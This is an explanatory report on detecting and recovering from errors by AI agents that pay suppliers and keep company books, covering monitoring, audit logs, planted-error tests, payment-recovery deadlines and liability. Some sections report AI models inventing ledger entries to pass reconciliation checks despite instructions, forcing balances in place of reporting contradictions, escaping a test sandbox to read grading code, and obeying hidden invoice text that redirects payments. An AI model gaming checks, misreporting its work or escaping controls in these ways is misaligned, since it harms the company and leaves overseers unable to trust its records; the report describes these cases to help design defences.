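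A supplier's complaint about a missing payment provides the same evidence as a statement, but usually not until the invoice is overdue. If Fabrikam pays a 30-day invoice on day 10 to earn a discount and the money goes to an impostor, Contoso has no reason to complain for another 20 days. Fabrikam can shorten the wait by sending Contoso a payment notice the day it releases the money, using contact details that predate any change of account. A supplier that receives a notice but no money will probably call within a few days. Tips from employees, the largest source of detected frauds in ACFE's survey, arrive at unpredictable times.

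Two records can also agree because they leave out the same thing. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reconciled a law firm's list of costs paid on behalf of clients with the matching account in the ledger. Both showed $0.00, so the model concluded that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense when they belonged in that account.

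### Duplicates and continuous monitoring

A search for exact duplicate invoice numbers misses an invoice that a clerk enters once as "INV-1047" and again as "1047". It also misses a second copy entered under a duplicate record for the same supplier. A looser search, such as for equal amounts within 30 days, would catch both, but it would also flag two genuine orders for the same model of computer.

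Real ledgers contain a lot of harmless repetition. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, studied the ledgers of four companies and found that between 3.9% and 19.8% of postings matched an earlier posting on all ten fields they analysed. In the largest ledger, almost 11,000 of about 280,000 postings were repeats. The fields included the accounts, the user and a measure of the amount. They did not include the invoice number or text, so a search for duplicates needs those details to be of much use.

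Continuous monitoring is software that reads new ERP entries soon after they appear and tests them against rules. It works well for detecting suspicious sequences. For example, someone might change a supplier's bank account, wait for the payment to go out, and then change the account back. A monthly review of current bank details would find nothing wrong, but a rule that flags two changes around one payment would catch it. Another rule can flag any login that posts a goods receipt and then clears the invoice that depended on it.

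Continuous monitoring software may check transactions far more often than anyone reads its alerts. Knight Capital's system sent 97 emails before the market opened, but they didn't prevent the trading losses that followed. Monitoring the ERP system also doesn't detect payments that someone enters directly in the bank's portal, so it doesn't replace bank reconciliation.

### How many alerts are real?

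Bad payments are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose a company makes 100,000 payments a year, 50 of which are bad, and a detector catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would flag 45 bad payments and about 1,000 good ones, so only about 4.3% of its 1,045 or so alerts would be real.

In general, if a share *p* of payments is bad, and the detector catches a share *s* of the bad ones and flags a share *f* of the good ones, the share of alerts that are real is

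*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

Reducing false alarms usually raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching extra bad payments does. If the detector caught all 50 bad payments, 4.8% of its alerts would be real. If it still caught 45 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of good payments, 31% of its roughly 145 alerts would be real.

The detector may still be acceptable even if most of its alerts are false. Reviewing 1,045 alerts a year at ten minutes each takes about 174 hours, or roughly 40 minutes per working day. That would find 45 bad payments, worth $225,000 at $5,000 each, although the company might not recover the money. The bigger danger is that alerts pile up. If the company ran the detector once a quarter, about 260 alerts would arrive together, and one person would need more than a week to review them. By then, some of the payments would be over three months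 old.

### Evidence on AI-based monitoring

The *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (ACFE and SAS, 2026) found that 43% of organisations used data analysis to monitor outgoing payments for fraud. A quarter used AI or machine learning somewhere in their anti-fraud analysis, up from 18% in 2024. SAS sells analytics software, and fewer than 1% of the ACFE members who received the survey gave usable answers, so the respondents may be keener on technology than most. The survey collected opinions about how well these tools work but did not measure their error rates.

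*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) did measure errors, testing detectors on 5,000 synthetic ledger entries, of which 50 were anomalies. The detectors were a set of fixed rules of the kind auditors use, language models, and Isolation Forest, a statistical program that looks for entries that are easy to separate from the rest. The last column of the table applies each detector's false-alarm rate to the 99,950 good payments in the earlier example.

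| Detector | Anomalies found, of 50 | False alarms, of 4,950 | False alarms among 99,950 good payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' rules | 50 | 942 | about 19,000 |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | about 3,400 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | about 9,400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | about 1,600 |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | about 240 |

In the test, 80% of Mistral 8B's alerts were correct. If only 0.05% of payments were bad, the same error rates would mean that about one alert in six was correct. Newer models may do better, but a company reading a vendor's accuracy figures should ask how common bad entries were in the test that produced them.

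Kadir and colleagues also used a real ledger, but nobody had labelled its errors, so they used the auditors' rules to decide which entries counted as anomalies. Their results therefore measure how well the models agreed with the rules, and can't show whether the models found anything the rules missed. One model, Gemma 7B, raised 32 false alarms when its prompt included Isolation Forest's verdict and 1,973 when it didn't. This suggests that a small change to a monitor's prompt could overwhelm the people who read its alerts.

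Gronewald and colleagues asked which kinds of error a reviewer would see first. They altered 1.5% of the postings in each of four ledgers, using five kinds of error, and had nine detectors rank the postings by how unusual they looked. On the largest ledger, three detectors scored almost perfectly on the usual measure, averaging 98 altered postings in their top 100. But at least 95 of those 98 were the same kind of error, postings to an account the company had never used. A reviewer with time for only 100 alerts would have seen few, if any, errors of the other four kinds.

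The detectors missed most of the errors in which the researchers had put a never-used account on the other side of the entry. No detector placed more than 15% of these postings in its first 100 on any of the four ledgers. This was partly because the researchers gave every main account its own column in the data but recorded most of the accounts on the other side only by how often they appeared.

In the same study, results were more mixed on a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries. Within their first 1,000 alerts, three detectors found all 60 entries that moved money through a rarely used second bank account. Hardly any detector found the 20 entries that settled a transaction against an unrelated one, which resembles an agent clearing a stray payment against the wrong invoice. A simple comparison of each settlement entry with the original transaction put all 20 in its first 1,000 alerts.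 That comparison was devised after the results were known, so it needs testing elsewhere, but it suggests that monitors should compare linked entries as well as check each one alone.

AI agents can also investigate a ledger. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company with 81 million orders and stores its records in a database modelled on Oracle's ERP software. Fourteen models had to find the culprits behind added frauds, including payouts diverted to changed bank accounts, and act. The score reflected the losses a model prevented and the revenue it lost by banning honest customers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the fraud tasks, with 66.1 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.0.

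These scores are not detection rates, and most of the frauds involved couriers and customers. The simulated records also omitted obsolete tables and conflicting figures, which made them cleaner than most companies' records. Still, the results support using an agent to investigate suspicious accounts while leaving a person to decide whether to block them.

### What a small sample can miss

An auditor who compares a payment with its source documents can find a false invoice that passed every automatic match, but small samples usually miss rare errors. If a share *r* of payments is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains at least one bad payment is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

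Suppose that 0.1% of payments are bad. A sample of 60 has about a 6% chance of containing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 payments, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. The auditor also has to recognise the bad payment.

A sample with no errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all 60 sampled payments are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the overall error rate is below about 5%. Among 100,000 payments, almost 5,000 could still be wrong.

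Choosing which payments to check by risk works much better. Suppose 200 payments went to recently changed accounts and 20 of those payments were bad. A random sample of 60 from this group would almost certainly contain at least one bad payment, and six on average. Fabrikam should still check a small random sample of everything else, because a sample drawn only from known risks will miss unexpected errors.

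### When the agent keeps the books

Detection becomes harder when an agent also keeps the records people use to check its work. In AccountingBench (2025), a test by the AI research group Penrose, models closed a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

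Errors built up because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If an agent books a $5,000 payment to the wrong account in January, that account is still wrong by $5,000 in February unless someone corrects it. According to Public Accountant, the models sometimes recorded transactions before correctly interpreting the source data, and then had trouble fixing their mistakes.

The models nevertheless kept passing the test's reconciliation checks. Readers in a discussion thread on frontpage quote Penrose's explanation that the models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. Penrose had explicitly told them not to. Human bookkeepers also force accounts to balance this way, and call the result a plug entry.

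These results come from models more than a year old. Newer models are much better at some finance work. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, averaged 90 points out of 100 on Argo-Bench's finance tasks, though agents in that test read finished books and did not have to keep them. APEX-Accounting, published in July 2026, is closer to everyday bookkeeping, with 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting bills. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria, and no model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts.

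Benchek and colleagues chose sets of tasks on which earlier models had done badly, so the average failure rate in ordinary bookkeeping is probably lower. Their test also uses a snapshot of each company at a single month-end, so it can't show whether newer models still let errors build up over a year, which is the most worrying part of the AccountingBench result.

Newer evidence suggests that pressure to balance the books can hide problems. In *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), models received bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents and had to produce ledger entries and a balance sheet. Some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction that the model was supposed to report. In one experiment, a program showed the model where its balance sheet did not match its own entries and let it revise its answer once.

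This feedback raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested. But scores for identifying contradictions in the documents fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though the last fall could have been chance. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that the feedback pushed models to reconcile figures when they should have reported a conflict. A company should therefore let its reconciliation agent leave differences unexplained, and should not judge it by how few remain. Someone should also review every entry the agent creates during reconciliation, however small.

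### What the log must hold

When someone finds a bad payment, they need to know how it happened and whether the same fault affected other payments. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles 20,000 invoice lines with purchase orders. If the final ledger is wrong, the total can't show whether the agent used the wrong supplier terms, miscalculated an adjustment, skipped an invoice, or slipped by one line and applied every later change to the wrong record. To find out, the company needs a log of each step for each invoice.

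| Item | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's own login and the user it worked for | Agent acting without a user's request |
| Instruction | The full request, its sender and the time | Payment nobody asked for |
| Source documents | Exact copies of everything the agent opened | Hidden text, or a contract the agent never read |
| Model and prompt | The version of each, with settings and tools | Fault that began with an update |
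| Rule results | Each check, the values compared and the outcome | Check that failed or did not run |
| Approver | The person's login, the time and the details on screen | Change made after approval |
| Payment | Payee, account, amount and bank reference | Difference between the approved and actual payment |

The software that gives documents to the agent should record which ones it opened, because the agent's own list of sources isn't reliable enough. In a FinBalance test of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citations barely helped. In the law firm example, the record of the model's steps showed that it had never opened the document with the rule for those $23,500 of fees, but this wasn't apparent from its final answer.

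The log also has to keep the agent's actual outputs, because rerunning the agent on the same inputs might not reproduce the mistake.

The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log. An agent that adds a false entry to make the books balance could also alter the log, perhaps because it treats a failed check as another problem to clear. The Bangladesh Bank thieves deleted their instructions from the bank's own records to hide the theft. A separate program should write the log to storage that accepts new records but no changes, using a password the agent never sees.

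The company can make tampering easier to spot by numbering the records and storing a hash with each one, a short code calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. To hide a change to one record, someone would have to recalculate its hash and every later one. Anyone who controls the whole log could do this, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to another system. It should also compare the log with the bank statement, because a payment that appears on the statement but not in the log went out by a route that nobody was recording.

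### Testing the monitor with planted errors

A month without alerts could mean that there were no bad payments or that the monitor isn't working. To find out which, a company can plant errors and see whether the monitor catches them:

1. Someone who doesn't run the monitor chooses the kinds of error to test, such as a reused invoice under a new number, a swapped bank account or a made-up entry that clears a difference.
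2. That person changes one detail in each of a set of real records, in a copy of the ledger, and keeps a list of the changes.
3. The monitor runs as usual, and the alerts go to the people who normally read them.
4. The tester counts how many errors of each kind they found, how long it took, and how many false alarms they had to read.

Changing one detail of a real record, as Gronewald and colleagues did, makes the test harder and more realistic than inventing the whole record. A test in the live system also shows whether anyone responds to an alert on a busy day, but it needs more care. The tester should use a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, and must remove the false entries before they reach the published accounts.

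The company should report the results separately for each kind of error, because a monitor that finds 95 of 100 planted errors could still have missed every swapped bank account. The company also needs to plant enough errors of each kind. If the monitor finds all of 20 swapped accounts, its true miss rate for them could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If it finds all of 60, the upper limit is about 5%.

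Training the monitor on reviewers' verdicts may not help it find the kinds of error it misses. In one of Gronewald and colleagues' experiments, a detector learned from simulated reviews of its own top alerts. The number of real errors per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of different kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight, so the detector mostly got better at finding kinds it already caught. Planted errors can give it examples of the kinds it misses, but the company then needs new ones for the next test.

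The list of planted errors must be inaccessible to every agent involved. While Tomitsuka and colleagues were developing Argo-Bench, one model escaped from a poorly isolated test environment and read the grading code. A monitoring agent with access to the tester's files could get a perfect score without detecting any errors.

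## When can the money be recovered and the agent's errors undone?

Whether a company can get a payment back depends on how it paid, what went wrong and whether the money is still in the recipient's account. If it pays a supplier twice through the US batch network, it has five banking days to reverse the second payment without the supplier's consent. If it wires $5,000 to an impostor, it can only ask for the money back, even if it notices within a minute. Ledger errors are much easier to undo because the company controls the ledger.

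### Deadlines for each payment method

ACH is the US network that moves payments between banks in batches. Fedwire carries wires, while RTP and FedNow carry instant payments. SEPA Instant, the equivalent for euros, moves money in under ten seconds at any hour, according to Payment Expert's *SEPA Instant payments* (2026). A stablecoin is a blockchain token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

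| Method and route | Time to finality | Grounds | Payer's deadline | Recipient's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Duplicate; wrong recipient, amount or date | Five banking days | Not needed, but the money must still be there |
| ACH return request | Settlement | Any | None set | Receiving bank decides |
| Fedwire return request | Immediate | Usually mistake or fraud | None set | Usually needed |
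| RTP return request | Seconds | Any | None set | Receiving bank decides |
| FedNow return request | Seconds | Any | 60 days as a guideline, except for fraud | Receiving bank decides |
| SEPA Instant recall | Under ten seconds | Duplicate, technical fault, fraud | 10 banking days, or 13 months for fraud | Not always needed |
| SEPA Instant request for recall | Under ten seconds | Wrong account or amount, or no stated reason | 13 months | Needed |
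| Card dispute | When the dispute period ends | Unauthorised use, goods not delivered as agreed | Often about 120 days | Not needed, but the seller can contest it |
| Stablecoin transfer | Seconds to minutes | None, though some issuers can freeze tokens | None | Needed, unless the issuer or a court steps in |

An ACH reversal is a second entry that takes the money back. Nacha, which writes the ACH rules, allows reversals only for listed errors, which do not include fraud, according to its *Reversals and Enforcement*. The company that sent the payment must notify the payee but does not need the payee's permission, according to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*. The payee's bank can still refuse the reversal if the account doesn't have enough money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) describes a company that sent duplicate payments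 and had a reversal returned for this reason. The company could try again, but only within the five banking days allowed for the first reversal.

For anything else, the company's bank can ask the receiving bank to return an ACH payment. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* says the receiving bank may refuse but must answer within ten banking days. A receiving bank that suspects fraud can also return the payment without being asked, within two banking days of settlement, or delay making the money available. The rules on suspected fraud cover someone who impersonates a supplier, but not a real supplier that bills for fake or poor-quality services. So they might help Fabrikam after the forged letter from "Contoso", but not with the consultancy that overstated its hours.

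Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026) would bring some returns forward to the banking day after settlement, but not until September 2028.

Wires and instant payments give the payer less recourse. A Federal Reserve notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes Fedwire settlement as "immediate, final, and irrevocable". RTP payments are equally final, according to The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2023). Once the receiving bank has answered a return request on RTP, the sending bank cannot submit another for the same payment, so the first request should include all the evidence. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) strongly recommend that receiving banks answer return requests by midnight on the next business day, or within ten business days if they need to investigate. The receiving bank can return all, part or none of the money.

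In Europe, whether the recipient must agree to return a payment depends partly on why it is being requested back. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SEPA Credit Transfer and SEPA Instant Credit Transfer Scheme* (2025) explains that after a recall for a duplicate or fraud, the recipient's bank can return the money without the recipient's agreement if the law or its contract with the recipient allows. If the payer entered the wrong amount or account number, the recipient must agree. The recipient's bank has 15 banking days to answer, and it must refuse if the recipient hasn't responded by then.

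Many companies would find an error only after the deadline. If Fabrikam searches for duplicates five days after the end of each 30-day month, it can still reverse ACH payments from only about the last three days, a tenth of the month's total. A nightly search would leave time to reverse almost all of them. Even a nightly search is too late to give Fabrikam a right to recover a wire or an instant payment, but it improves the chance that the money is still in the recipient's account.

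### How much money banks manage to freeze

The FBI can ask banks to freeze stolen money before the thief moves it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), its recovery team started this process in 3,900 incidents in 2025. Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion in those incidents, and banks froze $679 million (58%) of it.

The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports a 61% success rate for transfers within the US. Subtracting those transfers from the total leaves 326 international incidents with a success rate of about 52%. The international incidents averaged about $1 million, compared with $233,000 for domestic ones.

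A company that has just paid an impostor probably has less than a 58% chance of getting the payment frozen. The FBI forwards a domestic case to the recipient's bank only if it meets certain criteria, and many victims report too late or not at all. In business email compromise, a false or hijacked email leads someone to send money to a thief. Companies and individuals reported $3 billion of losses from this fraud in 2025, according to an FBI brochure. Even if it accounted for all $1.16 billion in the freezing process, about $1.8 billion of the losses never entered that process.

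The 58% is also a share of the money, so a few large successes could hide many small failures. A freeze only keeps the money where it is. The victim still has to get it back, which may take a court case if several victims paid into the same account.

The FBI's totals do not show how the success rate changes with each hour of delay. In a 2016 advisory, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, reported greater success when victims alerted law enforcement within 24 hours, but gave no rates. Without this data, a company cannot easily estimate the value of finding a bad wire in two hours instead of ten.

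Acting quickly helps, but recovery doesn't depend only on speed. In April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI had already asked for a freeze on that account in March, after an earlier fraud, so the receiving bank questioned the new wire and the city's bank recalled it. In August, two homebuyers wired $449,000 to an impostor. Their lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but the full amount was still in the account when the FBI asked for a freeze. The FBI chose these cases as successes, so they are weak evidence of how often a late request works.

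### Who bears the loss: the company or its bank?

If the money isn't recovered, a US company will usually bear the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs commercial payment orders. All 50 states have adopted Article 4A in nearly identical form.

A company has to pay for any order it authorised. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* also makes it responsible for orders that bind it under the law of agency, which determines when one party's actions commit another. If a forged letter deceives Fabrikam's treasurer into paying an impostor, Fabrikam has still authorised the payment.

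An order that the company did not authorise can still bind the company if the order passed an agreed security procedure. The New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025) defines this as a procedure for confirming that an order came from the customer or for detecting errors in it. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must have followed it in good faith. Teaching materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law (2025) cite New York cases to show that the bank owes a refund only if the order was neither authorised nor effective under the security procedure.

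Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, according to the text published by the Kentucky Legislature. If a company turns down a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in a record to be bound by it, the weaker one also counts as reasonable. A company that wants its agent to pay faster and so refuses its bank's offer of a second approver may lose one of its few arguments for a refund.

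The company can also shift the loss of an unauthorised order back to the bank if it proves that the order did not come from anyone it had trusted with payments, or from anyone who got into its systems or obtained the means of access from a source it controlled. Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders* shows that in New York's revised text, in force since June 2026, those means include access devices and software. It does not matter whether the company was at fault. A theft through the bank's own systems might meet this test, but a theft through the company's agent probably wouldn't.

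Article 4A treats erroneous orders separately. Suppose Fabrikam and its bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting wrong amounts, and Fabrikam's agent sends Contoso $50,000 instead of $5,000. If Fabrikam followed the procedure and the bank would have caught the error by following it too, the bank bears the extra $45,000 and has to try to recover it from Contoso. Similar rules cover duplicates and payments to the wrong recipient. Once the bank notifies Fabrikam of the payment, Fabrikam must take ordinary care to spot the error and must report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days. Without an agreed procedure, Fabrikam bears the loss unless Contoso returns the money.

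### When the agent had valid credentials

Goodwin considers it largely settled when a customer is responsible to its bank for payments. A customer who gives credentials to someone else, human or AI, is responsible for the payments that follow, unless the bank knew the customer had withdrawn permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedure. If hidden text in an invoice makes Fabrikam's agent pay an attacker, the bank sees a valid login and a valid order. Fabrikam might argue it never authorised that payment, but the order would probably still bind it.

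The outcome of a dispute between a company and its agent's supplier is much less certain. Article 4A does not cover such a dispute, so it depends on the contract and general legal principles. According to Goodwin, the important facts are what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The agent's supplier could argue that "pay our overdue bills" included an invoice with no purchase order, and Fabrikam could argue that no sensible clerk would have paid it. A written policy with limits on amounts and payees would leave less room for this argument.

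US consumers have more protection when a stranger takes money from their bank account, but sharing credentials weakens that protection. Under Regulation E, a transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded their instructions. Credit card users can still dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the seller usually bears the loss.

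No published US ruling appears to have applied Article 4A to a payment by an AI agent. Visa and Mastercard have issued rules or guidance on agents' purchases, and Visa requires companies that offer such agents to register, enforce the user's limits and keep records. The AI AGENT Act, introduced in the Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. But as Luitel points out, it would not expressly require records that link a user's instruction to the final charge across several companies.

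### What insurance might cover

Crime insurance can cover payments to impostors, but US courts have disagreed about similar policy wording. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the insurer Travelers had to cover American Tooling Center, a Michigan manufacturer that had paid about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. The policy covered losses "directly caused" by computer fraud. Two years earlier, another appeals court had ruled against the oil company Apache, which had sent about $7 million to an impostor's accounts. An Apache employee had tried to check the new bank details by phone, but had called the number on a forged letter. The court considered the false email only one step in a longer chain of events.

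Both cases involved human staff and an outside thief. A fraud policy is poorly suited to an agent that misreads a decimal point, because nobody has committed fraud. A company that lets an agent make payments should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers both the agent's own errors and cases where outsiders deceive it, and what limit applies to each.

### The response, in order

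Once someone finds a bad payment, the company should take these steps in order.

1. Suspend the agent's payment rights, both in the ERP system and at the bank. Tell the bank in writing, because the company may remain responsible for the agent's orders until the bank knows that its permission has ended.
2. Stop queued payments, including recurring schedules and files that someone has uploaded but not yet released.
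3. Contact the bank and ask for a reversal, recall or freeze. The FBI also advises US victims to request a letter of indemnity, which protects the other bank if it returns the money, and to file a complaint at its internet-crime centre.
4. Preserve the logs, the agent's stored memory and the documents it read, before anyone restarts or updates it.
5. Find every transaction made under the same prompt, model version or supplier record.
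6. Correct the ledger with reversing entries, which cancel an earlier entry without deleting it.
7. Repair the source data, such as a false account number in the vendor master.
8. Test the repaired agent, then restore its access with a low payment limit.

If two people are available, one should call the bank while the other suspends the agent. A thief can empty an account in minutes, whereas legitimate payments can wait a few hours or be sent manually while the agent is suspended.

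The fifth step needs more than one search, because a fault can spread in different ways. A false account number for Contoso affects every payment to Contoso since someone entered it. A bad prompt may affect invoices from hundreds of suppliers, but only after the prompt was changed. The company should also look for payments with no obvious connection to the first. The FBI warns that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transactions to different accounts at several banks.

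Repairing the source data includes correcting the agent's memory. If the agent has saved a note that Contoso uses the new account, correcting the vendor master will not remove the note. One successful test does not prove that the repair worked. The agent needs dozens of test runs, for the same reason that a monitor needs to be tested with many planted errors.

### Restarting a half-finished batch

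Suspending an agent in the middle of a batch can cause duplicate payments when someone restarts it. Suppose Fabrikam's agent is releasing 100 payments of $5,000 each, and a manager suspends it after the bank has accepted 60. The ERP system has marked only 55 as paid, because the bank's confirmations for the other five haven't arrived. If the restarted agent pays the 45 invoices that still look unpaid, it will pay five of them a second time, and Fabrikam will have to recover $25,000.

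If the agent restarts or loses its connection, retrying under the same payment identifier prevents a duplicate payment, provided the bank or the release program rejects repeated identifiers. The ERP system should create the identifier before the agent first contacts the bank, because the check fails if the agent makes up a new one after each restart.

The Federal Reserve Banks' procedures for FedNow use this method when a bank moves its own funds and gets no response. The bank waits at least 25 seconds, then asks for the status of the transfer. If FedNow has no record of it, the bank can resend it under the original message identifier. If FedNow rejected the transfer because of an error, the bank corrects the error and resends the transfer under a new identifier. A company can apply the same rule when paying suppliers by keeping the original identifier whenever it doesn't know what happened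 to a payment.

Identifiers may not help if the second payment goes through a different payment system. An employee who thinks an ACH payment is stuck might wire the money instead, and the bank would see two unrelated payments. The ERP system should keep the invoice locked until someone has confirmed what happened to the first payment.

Restoring the ERP system from a backup is even riskier. If Fabrikam restores last night's copy to remove an agent's bad entries, it also erases the record of every good payment made since then. The suppliers still have their money, but the system lists their invoices as unpaid. Fabrikam should compare the restored ledger with the bank's record of outgoing payments before it allows new ones.

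Trying to recover a payment can also cause duplicates. A bank might return a payment at the company's request while a reversal of the same payment is already on its way, so the money is taken from the supplier twice. Nacha's rules include a procedure for when a bank has returned both an erroneous entry and its reversal. One person should therefore keep a list of every recovery request, with the payment identifier and the outcome.

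### Undoing the entry and recovering the cash

A company can nearly always correct a ledger entry, even months later, but the correction has to reflect what happened to the cash. If it has already published its accounts and the error was material, it may have to correct those as well.

If Fabrikam pays an impostor the $5,000 it owes Contoso, the ledger shows Contoso's invoice as paid. The correction should restore the debt to Contoso but leave cash as it is, because the money has left Fabrikam's account. The other side of the entry is a $5,000 claim against the recipient if Fabrikam is likely to recover the money, or a $5,000 loss if it isn't. Cancelling the whole original entry would also restore the cash, so the ledger would not match the bank statement.

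Suppose the bank later recovers $3,000. Fabrikam adds that to its cash and records the remaining $2,000 as a loss. It normally still has to pay Contoso the $5,000 price of the computers, so they cost it $7,000 in total, plus the staff time spent on recovery.

A duplicate payment to an honest supplier is much easier to correct. Contoso can refund the second $5,000 or deduct it from the next invoice, without involving either bank. Contoso has to agree, and even a legitimate recipient may refuse, as Citibank found with Revlon's lenders. If Contoso goes bankrupt before it repays the money, Fabrikam may have to wait with the other creditors and recover only part of it.

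## How should a company divide the controls for each kind of action?

A company should check an agent's action in advance if the company could not undo a mistake in time. Otherwise, it can rely on later review. Later review suits most ledger entries, but changes to a supplier's bank details need a check first. For payments, the choice depends on the amount, the payment method and how quickly somebody would notice an error.

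### The time condition

The timing rule comes from computer security. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, measures protection in time and considers a system secure if an attacker needs longer to get through its protection than the defender needs to detect the attack and react. Schwartau's example is a jewellery shop with a plain glass window. The glass doesn't delay a thief, the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the owner needs to know how much a thief can take in 121 seconds.

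After a company releases a payment, the recovery window takes the place of the glass. Detective and corrective controls protect the cash only if

detection time + response time < recovery window.

Response time is easy to underestimate. Schwartau divides it into the time needed to notify someone, get that person to a place where they can act, and fix the problem. In one example, software detects a network attack in ten seconds, but the response takes nine minutes.

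Suppose Fabrikam pays Contoso twice through ACH, and the second payment settles on a Wednesday. A search finds the duplicate that night, but the clerk doesn't read the results until Friday, and the only manager who can request a reversal is away until the following Thursday. Fabrikam's right to reverse the payment expires the day before the manager returns, five banking days after settlement. Because the search was already quick, naming a deputy who could request the reversal would have helped more than buying a faster search.

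A company has no fixed window for recovering a wire sent to an impostor, because the window closes when the thief moves the money. It can only estimate how much it will recover. As an illustration, if half of the money left in impostors' accounts disappeared every 12 hours, a company that reached the receiving bank in 12 hours could hope to recover half, and one that took two days could hope to recover about 6%.

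### What each control saves

The time condition shows whether later checks can save money, but not how much to spend on them. For that, a company can estimate

total cost = exposed amount × (1 − share blocked) × (1 − share detected × share recovered) + control costs.

Everything before the plus sign is the remaining loss.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company makes 100,000 payments a year of $5,000 each and 0.1% of them are bad, which puts $500,000 at risk. Preventive controls cost $30,000 and block 80% of the bad payments. Detective controls cost $20,000 and find 90% of the bad payments that go out. The company recovers 60% of the money in the bad payments it finds if its payment system is reversible, and 10% if its payments are final.

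| Controls | Total cost, reversible payments | Total cost, final payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Detection alone | $250,000 | $475,000 |
| Prevention alone | $130,000 | $130,000 |
| Both | $96,000 | $141,000 |

For example, if the company uses only detection on a reversible system, it recovers 54% (90% × 60%) of the $500,000. It loses the other $230,000 and pays $20,000 for the controls.

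Prevention alone beats detection alone on both systems. Adding detection to prevention saves another $34,000 on the reversible system. On the irreversible system, it costs the company a net $11,000, because the company spends $20,000 to recover $9,000. With these figures, adding detection pays for itself only if the company recovers more than about 22% of the money it finds missing.

Averages like these can mislead, because the bad payments that get past prevention are often the hardest to recover. Suppose the 100 bad payments consist of 60 duplicates and 40 payments to impostors. The company recovers 80% of the duplicates it finds and 30% of the payments to impostors, an average of 60%. Its preventive checks block 57 duplicates and 23 payments to impostors, or 80% overall. Of the 20 payments that still go out, 17 go to impostors, so the recovery rate falls to 37.5%. The total cost with both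 types of control is about $116,000 instead of $96,000. It's better to run the formula separately for each kind of error.

### Errors that a control creates

Accounting researchers began to model controls this way in the 1970s. Cushing (1973), in *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*, an early version of a 1974 article, applied reliability theory, which engineers use to estimate how often a system of parts will work. Vasarhelyi (1980), in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*, reproduces the formula. If a share *R* of payments is correct before a control, the share that is correct afterwards is

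*R* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*) + (1 − *R*) × *e* × *c*.

Here, *s* is the chance that the control leaves a good payment alone, and *d* is the chance that staff recognise a false alarm and change nothing. For a bad payment, *e* is the chance that the control flags it, and *c* is the chance that staff then correct it.

Unlike the cost formula, Cushing's formula counts the errors that a control introduces. Suppose a control checks the same 100,000 payments and flags 80 of the 100 bad ones. Staff correct 76 of those 80, so 24 of the 100 stay bad. The control also flags 1% of the good payments, or 999. If staff recognise 98% of these as false alarms, they wrongly cancel or change about 20 good payments, and 44 errors remain in total. If they recognise only 90%, they wrongly cancel or change about 100, and the company ends up with 124 errors, more than the 100 it started with.

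Those errors don't all cost the same. Cancelling a good payment may only mean a late fee, while a stolen payment can cost the full $5,000. Ballou and Pazer (1987) built costs into a model of this kind, including the cost of corrections and a penalty for uncorrected errors. Their model also lets designers vary the position of each control. For a false account number, an early control is usually much cheaper. The company can expose the false number with one phone call when the letter arrives, but after a month of payments it may have dozens of recovery requests to make.

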